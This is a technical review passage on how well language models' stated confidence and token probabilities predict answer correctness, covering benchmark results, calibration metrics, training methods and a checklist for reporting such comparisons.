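The most visible fault of stated confidence is that models keep giving the same few high numbers. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found that Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of 1,000 trivia questions, although it got only 57.2% right. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554, barely above chance.

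Bunching of stated confidences limits AUROC even if the few low numbers are well chosen. Suppose a model gets 600 questions right and 400 wrong, and states 95% confidence in every answer except 40 of the wrong ones, for which it states 50%. Every low number marks a mistake, but 90% of the comparisons between a right and a wrong answer are ties, so the AUROC is only 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

Reasoning models also overstate their confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* sampled answers to maths problems from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidence values were below 0.5, and most wrong answers also got high values.

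### Right answers and plausible wrong ones

Stated confidence may also depend too little on the answer. Seo and colleagues gave models different answers to the same question and compared the probabilities they assigned to each confidence rating. For Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, these probabilities often barely changed with the answer. Some of the sampled trivia answers may have been rewordings of one another, which should get similar ratings. This is less of a concern for the multiple-choice questions, where the answers were the listed options.

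Kim and Kang tested whether models state more confidence in right answers. They wrote an answer after "Guess:" and had the model add only the probability, without saying where the answer came from. When they inserted the model's own answer, its stated confidence changed by at most 0.022 in any setting, so the method gives results close to those from the usual way of asking.

| Answer supplied | Compared with | Difference in average stated confidence |
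|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Another model's wrong answer | +0.056 |
| Model's own wrong answer | Another model's wrong answer | +0.044 |
| Reference answer (TriviaQA) | First alternative form on the dataset's list | +0.114 |

The model's stated confidence was only 0.056 higher on average for the right answer than for a plausible wrong one. It was higher for the right answer in 32% of the pairs, equal in 46%, and lower in 22%. Counting ties as half, the right answer got the higher confidence 55% of the time.

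On TriviaQA, the form of a correct answer affected stated confidence about twice as much as correctness did across all four datasets. The reference form matched the models' own correct answers in 77% of cases, compared with 18% for the alternative. Stated confidence therefore depends more on wording than it should in principle.

These results seem to conflict with those of Kumaran and colleagues, who found that stated confidence draws on the answer. When they replaced the answer's representation with an average one, high confidence fell to the lowest level. When Seo and colleagues hid the answer behind filler tokens, untrained models remained confident. The two studies used different models and replacements, which may explain some of the conflict. Kim and Kang's results also suggest that a model can notice an answer that doesn't fit the question. When given the answer to a different question,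 the models stated an average confidence of only 0.183. They may be judging whether an answer is plausible, which would lead them to state low confidence in an absurd answer but not in a believable mistake.

Comparing answers to the same question is also a harder test than most evaluations. On the models' own answers to different questions, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702, probably because it partly reflects how hard each question is. A signal of difficulty helps in deciding which questions to decline, but much less in choosing between two answers to the same question.

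### Results for frontier models

Most of these experiments used small open models, and larger ones can do much better. ConfidenceBench contains 200 private multiple-choice questions, 50 each on spatial reasoning, precise calculation, finding a particular word in a well-known text, and facts the model can't know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk on a certain day. Each of 15 models answered every question three times.

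The table includes the Brier score that each model would get if it always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence. For a model that is right 76% of the time, this is 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.182.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
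| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0.096 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview have the same Brier score, but more of Gemini Pro's score comes from its higher accuracy. Opus's stated confidence adds more information, since it improves on the model's constant-confidence baseline by 0.079, compared with 0.040 for Gemini Pro. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored far better with a stated confidence of 55% for every answer.

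ffrench-Constant and colleagues use a baseline of 0.1875 for all models and report that five did worse. That is the score for guessing at random and stating 25%, so it isn't a fair test of the confidence of a model with higher accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 is one of the five, but its stated confidence was still more useful than a constant.

The mix of questions probably makes stated confidence look more informative than it would on an ordinary exam. The calculations were easy for nearly all the models, and nobody could know the answers to the last category. A model can therefore get a good score partly by recognising the type of question. The human result is only a rough guide, since it comes from one volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. The volunteer's reported scores on the four equal-sized categories also average 66%, which doesn't match the overall 70.5%.

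After correcting errors in the benchmark, Meyer and colleagues report even better ranking, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for their two models. But the models made only nine and eight mistakes, so these figures are very uncertain.

### Reasoning before the number

Models usually seem to state their confidence more accurately when they reason first. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

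A likely reason is that the trace may contain alternatives and doubts that the model can use when it states its confidence. Podolak and Verma (2025) found in *Read Your Own Mind* that DeepSeek-R1-32B was overconfident when it answered and then stated its confidence in the default way. Making it reason at length first produced much more useful numbers, even for simple factual questions. A separate model that read only the trace gave similar confidences, so the information seems to be in the written text. Reasoning may therefore improve stated confidence even when it makes the answer's likelihood less informative.

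More reasoning doesn't always help. On ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort. The last two are too close to separate, given how much the scores varied between runs.

Miao and Ungar report a seemingly opposite result. When a model only rated its confidence, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When it rated its confidence and solved the problem in the same reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination", but in the combined prompt they asked for the confidence rating before the solution. The model hadn't written any reasoning when it gave the rating, so the result is better evidence against asking for the rating first than against asking for it after the reasoning.

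### Training a model to state its confidence

Training can make stated confidence much better calibrated. *ConfTuner* trains the model with a Brier score applied to the probabilities of the possible confidence tokens. Seo and colleagues' method, ADVICE, trains the model to give different confidences to a right and a wrong answer to the same question. They tested both methods on trivia questions like those used to train ADVICE, and on MMLU, which ADVICE was not trained on.

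| Model | TriviaQA ECE: untrained | ConfTuner | ADVICE | MMLU ECE: untrained | ConfTuner | ADVICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.9% | 5.2% | 10.4% | 26.9% | 13.9% | 8.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 32.8% | 8.1% | 14.5% | 35.3% | 36.0% | 28.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% | 5.7% | 6.2% | 21.0% | 11.0% | 5.6% |

ConfTuner did better on the trivia questions and ADVICE on MMLU. The comparison slightly favours ADVICE, because the results average over confidence stated as digits and as letter grades, and only ADVICE had trained on both. For Mistral-7B on MMLU, ConfTuner left the ECE almost unchanged but raised AUROC from 0.515 to 0.708. The model had learned to rank its answers to new questions by how likely they were to be correct, but its stated confidence was still far too high.

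ADVICE also seems to make models rely more on their answer when stating their confidence. After training, their stated confidence dropped when Seo and colleagues hid the answer, whereas before training it had stayed high.

The choice of training examples can determine whether training works. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions and trained Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on how many were right. The original, preregistered plan kept only questions where the most common answer was right. Nearly all the remaining confidence targets were high, so the model saw almost no examples of low confidence, and its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

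Training on all 2,000 questions raised AUROC to 0.774, but the model then stated either 5% or 95% confidence almost every time. It was right 22% of the time when it said 5% and 77% of the time when it said 95%, so its stated confidence was about 18 points too extreme. Its accuracy also fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. Cacioli tried this version only after the planned one failed, so the result needs confirmation.

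Reinforcement learning has a related difficulty. One common reward is

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. A wrong answer gets −0.81 at confidence 0.9 and −0.04 at 0.2, so the model should learn to state low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. However, it learns only from numbers it actually generates. If it almost never says 0.2, it rarely gets the better reward for doing so.

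*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* addresses this with CalibSFT, a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The target confidence for each answer is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the answer's label (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a problem 40% of the time, its right answers get a target of 0.7 and its wrong ones 0.2, which average 0.4 over all attempts. The training set contains equal numbers of examples for each target value, so training also covers low and middling confidence.

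| Training of Qwen3-8B | Maths: ECE | Maths: AUROC | Other reasoning: ECE | Other reasoning: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 0.719 | 46.9% | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 14.2% | 0.799 | 25.5% | 0.612 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 14.5% | 0.824 | 31.2% | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then reinforcement learning | 8.6% | 0.863 | 18.2% | 0.713 |

Both stages used only maths problems. On other kinds of question, CalibSFT alone nearly halved the ECE but lowered AUROC. The model was less overconfident, but its stated confidence was a worse guide to which answers were correct. With both stages, the ECE was still about twice as high on those questions as on maths.

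## Comparing the two on the same answers

Published comparisons disagree about whether stated confidence or token probabilities better predict correctness. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things, but sometimes just changing the prompt after which the token probabilities are read changes which method scores better.

### Why the early studies disagree

Three earlier studies each seem to favour a different score. Tian and colleagues found stated confidence better calibrated than the model's own probabilities. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) found token probabilities better on less common questions. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that agreement among sampled answers beat stated confidence.

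Details in Kim and Kang's review make these results easier to reconcile. Tian and colleagues had no access to token probabilities, so they sampled ten answers and counted how often each appeared. Their result therefore favours stated confidence over sample agreement, not over the answer's likelihood. Ni and colleagues used the likelihood, but they asked the model only to mark its answer as certain or uncertain, so the stated score could take just two values.

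Tian et al. and Xiong et al. both compared stated confidence with sampling, but they reached opposite conclusions. One possible reason is that Xiong et al. had the model reason before each sampled answer, which usually makes agreement among the samples more informative.

This mixing of measures is common. Kim and Kang's review includes the nine methods that combine token probabilities, three that use P(True) or something similar, and three that count sampled answers. One of the nine covers the whole reasoning trace instead of the final answer.

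Two newer studies in the review have more careful designs. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) compared token probabilities with confidence stated in numbers and in words, using one prompt template for all three. Their token score is the length-normalised likelihood of the whole response, so it may include tokens that aren't part of the answer.

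Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) compared four scores on the same stored long answers to scientific questions: stated confidence, P(True), a product of token-level confidence scores, and the share of ten samples with the same meaning. Their conclusion, given in the title *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, fits the earlier case for using sample agreement on long answers.

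### How the scoring context can change the winner

Kim and Kang's experiment with scoring contexts, described earlier, is also the most controlled comparison, because only the token score changed. For each of their 20 combinations of model and dataset, they calculated the gap between the two kinds of confidence. The gaps below are written so that a positive number always favours the token score:

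$$g_{\text{ECE}} = \text{ECE}_{\text{stated}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{token}} \qquad g_{\text{AUROC}} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{token}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{stated}}$$

With the token score read after the bare question, the ECE gap between it and the stated confidence averaged 0.304, ignoring its sign. Reading the score after the prompt that generated the answer changed that gap by 0.287 on average. For AUROC, the average gap was 0.145 and the average change was 0.189. The choice of context therefore mattered about as much as the choice between the token score and the stated confidence.

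The better-calibrated score changed in 8 of the 20 settings. In all eight, the 95% intervals for both gaps excluded zero, so the changes are unlikely to be due to chance. The score with the higher AUROC also changed in 8 settings by this standard, and in 13 counting changes that could be noise.

Whether the winner changes can depend on the model's accuracy. The table below reuses the averages from the earlier example about correctness rules: 0.85 for stated confidence and 0.15 or 0.73 for the token score. Each ECE is therefore again the absolute difference between the average and overall accuracy.

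| Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of token score after the bare question | ECE of token score after the generating prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.43 |

At an accuracy of 0.70, stated confidence does better after the bare question, while the token score does better after the generating prompt. In both contexts, the token score does better at an accuracy of 0.30 and stated confidence does better at 0.80. These results don't depend on how well either score separates right answers from wrong ones.

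AUROC measures that separation. The table gives the average AUROC gap in four contexts, where the average for stated confidence is always 0.702.

| Text before the answer | AUROC gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question, with the answer opening the reply | −0.134 | −0.145 to −0.123 |
| Bare question, with "Answer:" opening the reply | −0.153 | −0.164 to −0.142 |
| Request for only a short guess | +0.019 | +0.009 to +0.029 |
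| Generating prompt | +0.055 | +0.046 to +0.065 |

Stated confidence ranks answers better than a token score taken after the bare question, but slightly worse than one taken after either prompt that asks for a short guess. Switching between those two prompts never changed which score was better by the stricter standard. The 8 changes in 20 are less worrying than they seem, because they come mostly from the bare question, which there is little reason to use. An evaluator who did use it would still conclude that stated confidence is much more informative, which is wrong for most uses.

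After the generating prompt, the token score also separated right answers from wrong ones more widely on average. Its averages for the two groups differed by 0.175, compared with 0.100 for stated confidence, which averaged 0.913 for right answers and 0.813 for wrong ones. The token score's average ECE was also lower, at 0.308 compared with 0.433, although both confidence scores were far too high.

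The result held for a second set of answers, which the models gave when asked only for a short guess. The token score had an AUROC of 0.775 when computed after the prompt that produced those answers, compared with 0.708 for stated confidence. In models of 14 to 72 billion parameters, changing the context also affected which score was better calibrated in seven of the 16 settings and which ranked answers better in five. When the original models answered multiple-choice questions with a letter, it never affected which score ranked answers better.

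### Easy questions, hard questions and sampling

Question difficulty can also determine which score looks better calibrated. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* asked five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters for an answer letter and then, in a follow-up request, for their confidence. The token score was that letter's probability, normalised over the options. These are the results for MMLU-Pro, the hardest of its five datasets.

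| Model | Accuracy | ECE of token score | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5% | 0.125 | 0.707 |

The token score was better calibrated for every model. This was also true when the models were asked for a percentage instead of a decimal. On the four easier datasets, however, the difference was usually small, and stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated.

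This pattern is expected from models that state high confidence for almost every question. A model that always says 90% has an ECE of 0.65 when it is right 25% of the time, but only 0.05 when it is right 85% of the time. Its confidence is equally uninformative in both cases. A study that uses only easy questions and reports only ECE could therefore make stated confidence look much better than it is.

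Nikas and colleagues also got better results from token probabilities than from stated confidence on multiple-choice questions, using seven models of up to 70 billion parameters. However, the way they treated unreadable outputs may exaggerate the difference.

Matta and colleagues compared stated confidence with P(True) and sample agreement, not with the answer's likelihood. They tested a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters on 1,500 short factual questions and sampled 16 answers to each. Sample agreement had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.559 and 0.596 for the other two scores. Its calibration error, measured with a variant of ECE that gives large errors more weight, was 0.251, compared with 0.778 and 0.700. This supports Xiong and colleagues' result over Tian and colleagues', at least for a reasoning model on hard questions.

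In the same experiment, neither stated confidence nor P(True) behaved like a probability across competing answers. A model's confidence in the different possible answers to a question should total 1, but the total differed from 1 by an average of 5.1 for stated confidence and 4.1 for P(True). A total can't be negative, so differences this large must come from totals far above 1, which means the model was often nearly certain of several incompatible answers. Sample agreement always totals 1 because each sample counts toward one answer.

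### Taking evidence away

Another way to compare the scores is to make a question harder and see whether each score falls. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* did this with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 300 five-option questions about short videos. The model saw up to 18 frames from each video in one condition and 6 in the other. It stated its confidence along with its answer in response to one prompt. The likelihood score was the probability of the most likely option under a separate prompt for only a letter.

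| | Up to 18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the stated-confidence prompt | 76.4% | 72.6% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.832 | 0.804 |
| Accuracy with the letter-only prompt | 82.4% | 81.3% |
| Average probability of the chosen option | 0.870 | 0.876 |

The study concludes that neither score tracks the evidence, because a 67% cut in frames lowered stated confidence by only 3% and slightly raised the option probability. This standard is too strict, since a calibrated score should fall with accuracy, not with the number of frames, and many questions can still be answered from six frames. With the stated-confidence prompt, accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points and stated confidence by 2.8, which is close to the drop a calibrated score would show.

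The option probability should have fallen only slightly in this test, since accuracy with the letter-only prompt dropped by just 1.1 points. A better test used six frames from only the first half of each video. Accuracy then dropped by 5.1 points, to 77.3%, but the average option probability fell by only 0.01. With frames from only the second half, accuracy dropped by 3.7 points and the option probability didn't fall.

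The results suggest that stated confidence responded slightly better to missing evidence, but they are far from conclusive. They come from one model, and changes of a few points on 300 questions could partly be chance. The two scores also came from separate requests whose answers differed in accuracy, so they don't always describe the same answer.

### Can one change without the other?

A change to the prompt or the model can affect an answer's likelihood and the stated confidence differently, which suggests that the two scores don't reflect a single underlying confidence. The clearest evidence is the result from *Not One Belief* described earlier, in which a further message usually raised an answer's likelihood without raising the stated confidence. Reasoning can also affect the scores differently, often making the likelihood less informative and the stated confidence more informative.

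Changing the prompt can change a model's stated confidence a great deal while its accuracy stays almost the same. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) compared the usual request for one answer and one number with a request for every plausible answer and probabilities that total 1. With the second prompt, the model's final answer is the one it gives the highest probability. The results are averages over three multiple-choice datasets, two of them medical.

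| Model | Request | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | One number | 53.5% | 0.425 | 0.658 |
| Qwen3-4B | Probabilities for all answers | 54.5% | 0.202 | 0.670 |
| GPT-4.1 | One number | 72.0% | 0.263 | 0.648 |
| GPT-4.1 | Probabilities for all answers | 71.4% | 0.136 | 0.760 |

The new request roughly halved the calibration error of both models. For Qwen3-4B it hardly changed the ranking, so most of the improvement came from the model stating lower confidence. Reinforcement learning with a reward for calibrated confidence had a similar effect on open-ended questions. It cut Qwen3-4B's ECE from 0.331 to 0.093, while accuracy rose only from 32.4% to 33.8%. Wang and colleagues report calibration for stated confidence but not for the answer's likelihood, so their results don't show whether the likelihood changed.

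Nikas and colleagues measured both answer likelihood and stated confidence after fine-tuning models to answer questions, using a penalty that kept changes in the models' activations mostly within directions associated with ambiguous text. On open-ended questions, this reduced the calibration error of Llama-3.3-70B's answer likelihood from 0.543 to 0.090, compared with 0.127 for ordinary fine-tuning. Stated confidence generally improved less. On multiple-choice questions, the penalised training made Llama's stated confidence more useful for deciding when to answer on MMLU, but not on TruthfulQA.

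This suggests that training a model to answer questions can improve its token probabilities without much improving the confidence it states. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Nikas and colleagues chose the training settings separately for each kind of confidence. Training could also have taught the models the format of the answers, which would affect the likelihood more than the stated number.

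### How the two compare on each attribute

| | Likelihood of the answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | How probable this wording is after a particular text | What the model writes when asked how likely the answer is to be right |
| Access | Needs log-probabilities, which many hosted models don't return | Works with any model that returns text |
| Cost | Almost nothing if saved during generation, otherwise one short scoring pass | A few extra tokens, or a second request |
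| Resolution | Nearly continuous, though often crowded close to 1 | Usually a few round numbers |
| Dependence on wording | Strong, for both the answer and the prompt | Weaker in principle, but still present |
| Ease of distortion | Easy to distort by accident, through the context or software settings | Easy to change on purpose, through an instruction or training |

In the video study, the low resolution of stated confidence made it hard to control how many questions the system answered. The system answered only when its stated confidence was above a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.71 to 0.83 hardly changed the share of questions answered, from 63.7% to 63.0%. Raising it to 0.92 cut the share to 17.3%, because most of the remaining answers had a stated confidence of exactly 0.9. No threshold would have made the system answer about 40% of the questions. Token probabilities usually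 allow finer control over this share.

Wording can even change which of two answers gets the higher stated confidence. In Kim and Kang's test with supplied trivia answers, stated confidence was 0.074 higher for the right answer than for a plausible wrong one when the right answer was in the dataset's preferred form. When the right answer was in the first alternative form on the dataset's list, its stated confidence was 0.019 lower than the wrong answer's.

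The two scores also go wrong in different ways. If a company tells its model to sound certain, the stated confidence might rise even if the answers stay the same. The likelihood is harder to change by instruction, but it can rise because the answer already appears in the conversation. An evaluator who controls the exact input can detect this second problem, but a company's hidden instruction may be impossible to see from outside.

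### What it may mean when they disagree

A model can give an answer a high likelihood but state low confidence in it. For example, it might reason through a maths problem, answer 1,428 with a likelihood of 0.99, and then state 50% confidence. The likelihood may be high only because the model had already reached 1,428 in its reasoning. The stated figure may reflect doubts the model expressed while reasoning, such as doubt about one of the steps.

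Sampling more traces helps distinguish these possibilities. If five out of ten reach 1,428, the 50% was probably more realistic. If all ten do, the stated confidence was probably too low, unless the model makes the same mistake every time.

The same disagreement can occur without any reasoning. Asked what colour makes bulls angry, a model might give "red" a high probability because people so often write it, but state low confidence because it has also learned that this is a myth. The stated confidence is the better guide here. A model may also state low confidence because it is habitually cautious on certain topics, such as medicine. In that case, it would also state low confidence on easy questions about the same topic.

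**Low likelihood, high stated confidence.** Suppose a model names "New York City" as the first capital of the United States under the Constitution, with a joint probability of 0.35 and a stated confidence of 90%. The first things to check are the scoring context and whether some of the probability went to other wordings, such as "NYC". If nine out of ten sampled answers meant New York City, however worded, the 90% would be reasonable.

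If the ten samples named five different cities, the low likelihood would be a better sign of a possible error than the stated confidence. But on a question with many right answers, such as the earlier one about primes below 208, the samples can vary and each answer can have a low likelihood yet still deserve high stated confidence.

An evaluator needs a set of answers labelled right or wrong, rather than a single answer, to tell which score to trust. The evaluator can collect, for example, all the answers with a likelihood above 0.8 and a stated confidence below 0.6, and calculate how many are right. If 85% are, the likelihood is the better guide for that group. Answers with a low likelihood and a high stated confidence need a separate check, because stated confidence could be the better guide for them.

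### What a comparison should report

Kim and Kang's audit of fifteen methods found that papers often leave out details a reader would need to repeat the comparison. All fifteen specify which answer the stated confidence refers to, but only twelve specify which text the likelihood score refers to, eleven give the full scoring context, and seven come with code. Even the eleven that give the context don't follow one convention, since six use a prompt with no request for confidence and five use a prompt that includes one.

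The audit covered a selected group of papers and relied on one person's ratings, so its counts are not estimates for the whole field. A second reading of nine of the studies changed four judgments, which is further evidence that the necessary details are hard to find.

The checklist below follows Kim and Kang's reporting items, with an example of what an evaluator might write for each.

| Item | Example entry |
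|---|---|
| Prompt and decoding that produced the answer | Full prompt in the appendix; greedy decoding; at most 32 new tokens |
| Answer scored | The model's own parsed answer, also used for the correctness label |
| Scoring context | The generating prompt with the model's chat template; reply opens with "Guess:" |
| Combination of token probabilities | Geometric mean over the answer's tokens |
| Correctness rule and answer format | Exact match after removing case and punctuation; free text |
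| Metrics | AUROC and ECE for both scores |
| ECE estimator | Ten bins of equal width |
| Uncertainty | 95% paired bootstrap interval for each gap; no winner named if it includes zero |
| Source of any supplied answer | None, or the exact text and where it came from |

Three more entries would prevent problems found in the other studies. The first is the parse rate for each model and prompt, along with how the evaluator handled unreadable outputs. The second is whether both scores came from the same request, because separate requests can produce different answers. The third is whether the model reasoned first, and whether that reasoning was in the context when the evaluator read each score.

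The token score is also worth calculating in a second reasonable context, such as a prompt that asks only for a short answer, if the compute budget allows. Kim and Kang tested six versions of the score, using three contexts and two ways of combining token probabilities. Whether the token score or the stated confidence was better calibrated depended on the version in 9 of the 20 settings, and which ranked answers better depended on it in 17. Some of those differences are small enough to be due to chance, but if the better score changes between two sensible versions, the result is not a finding about the model.
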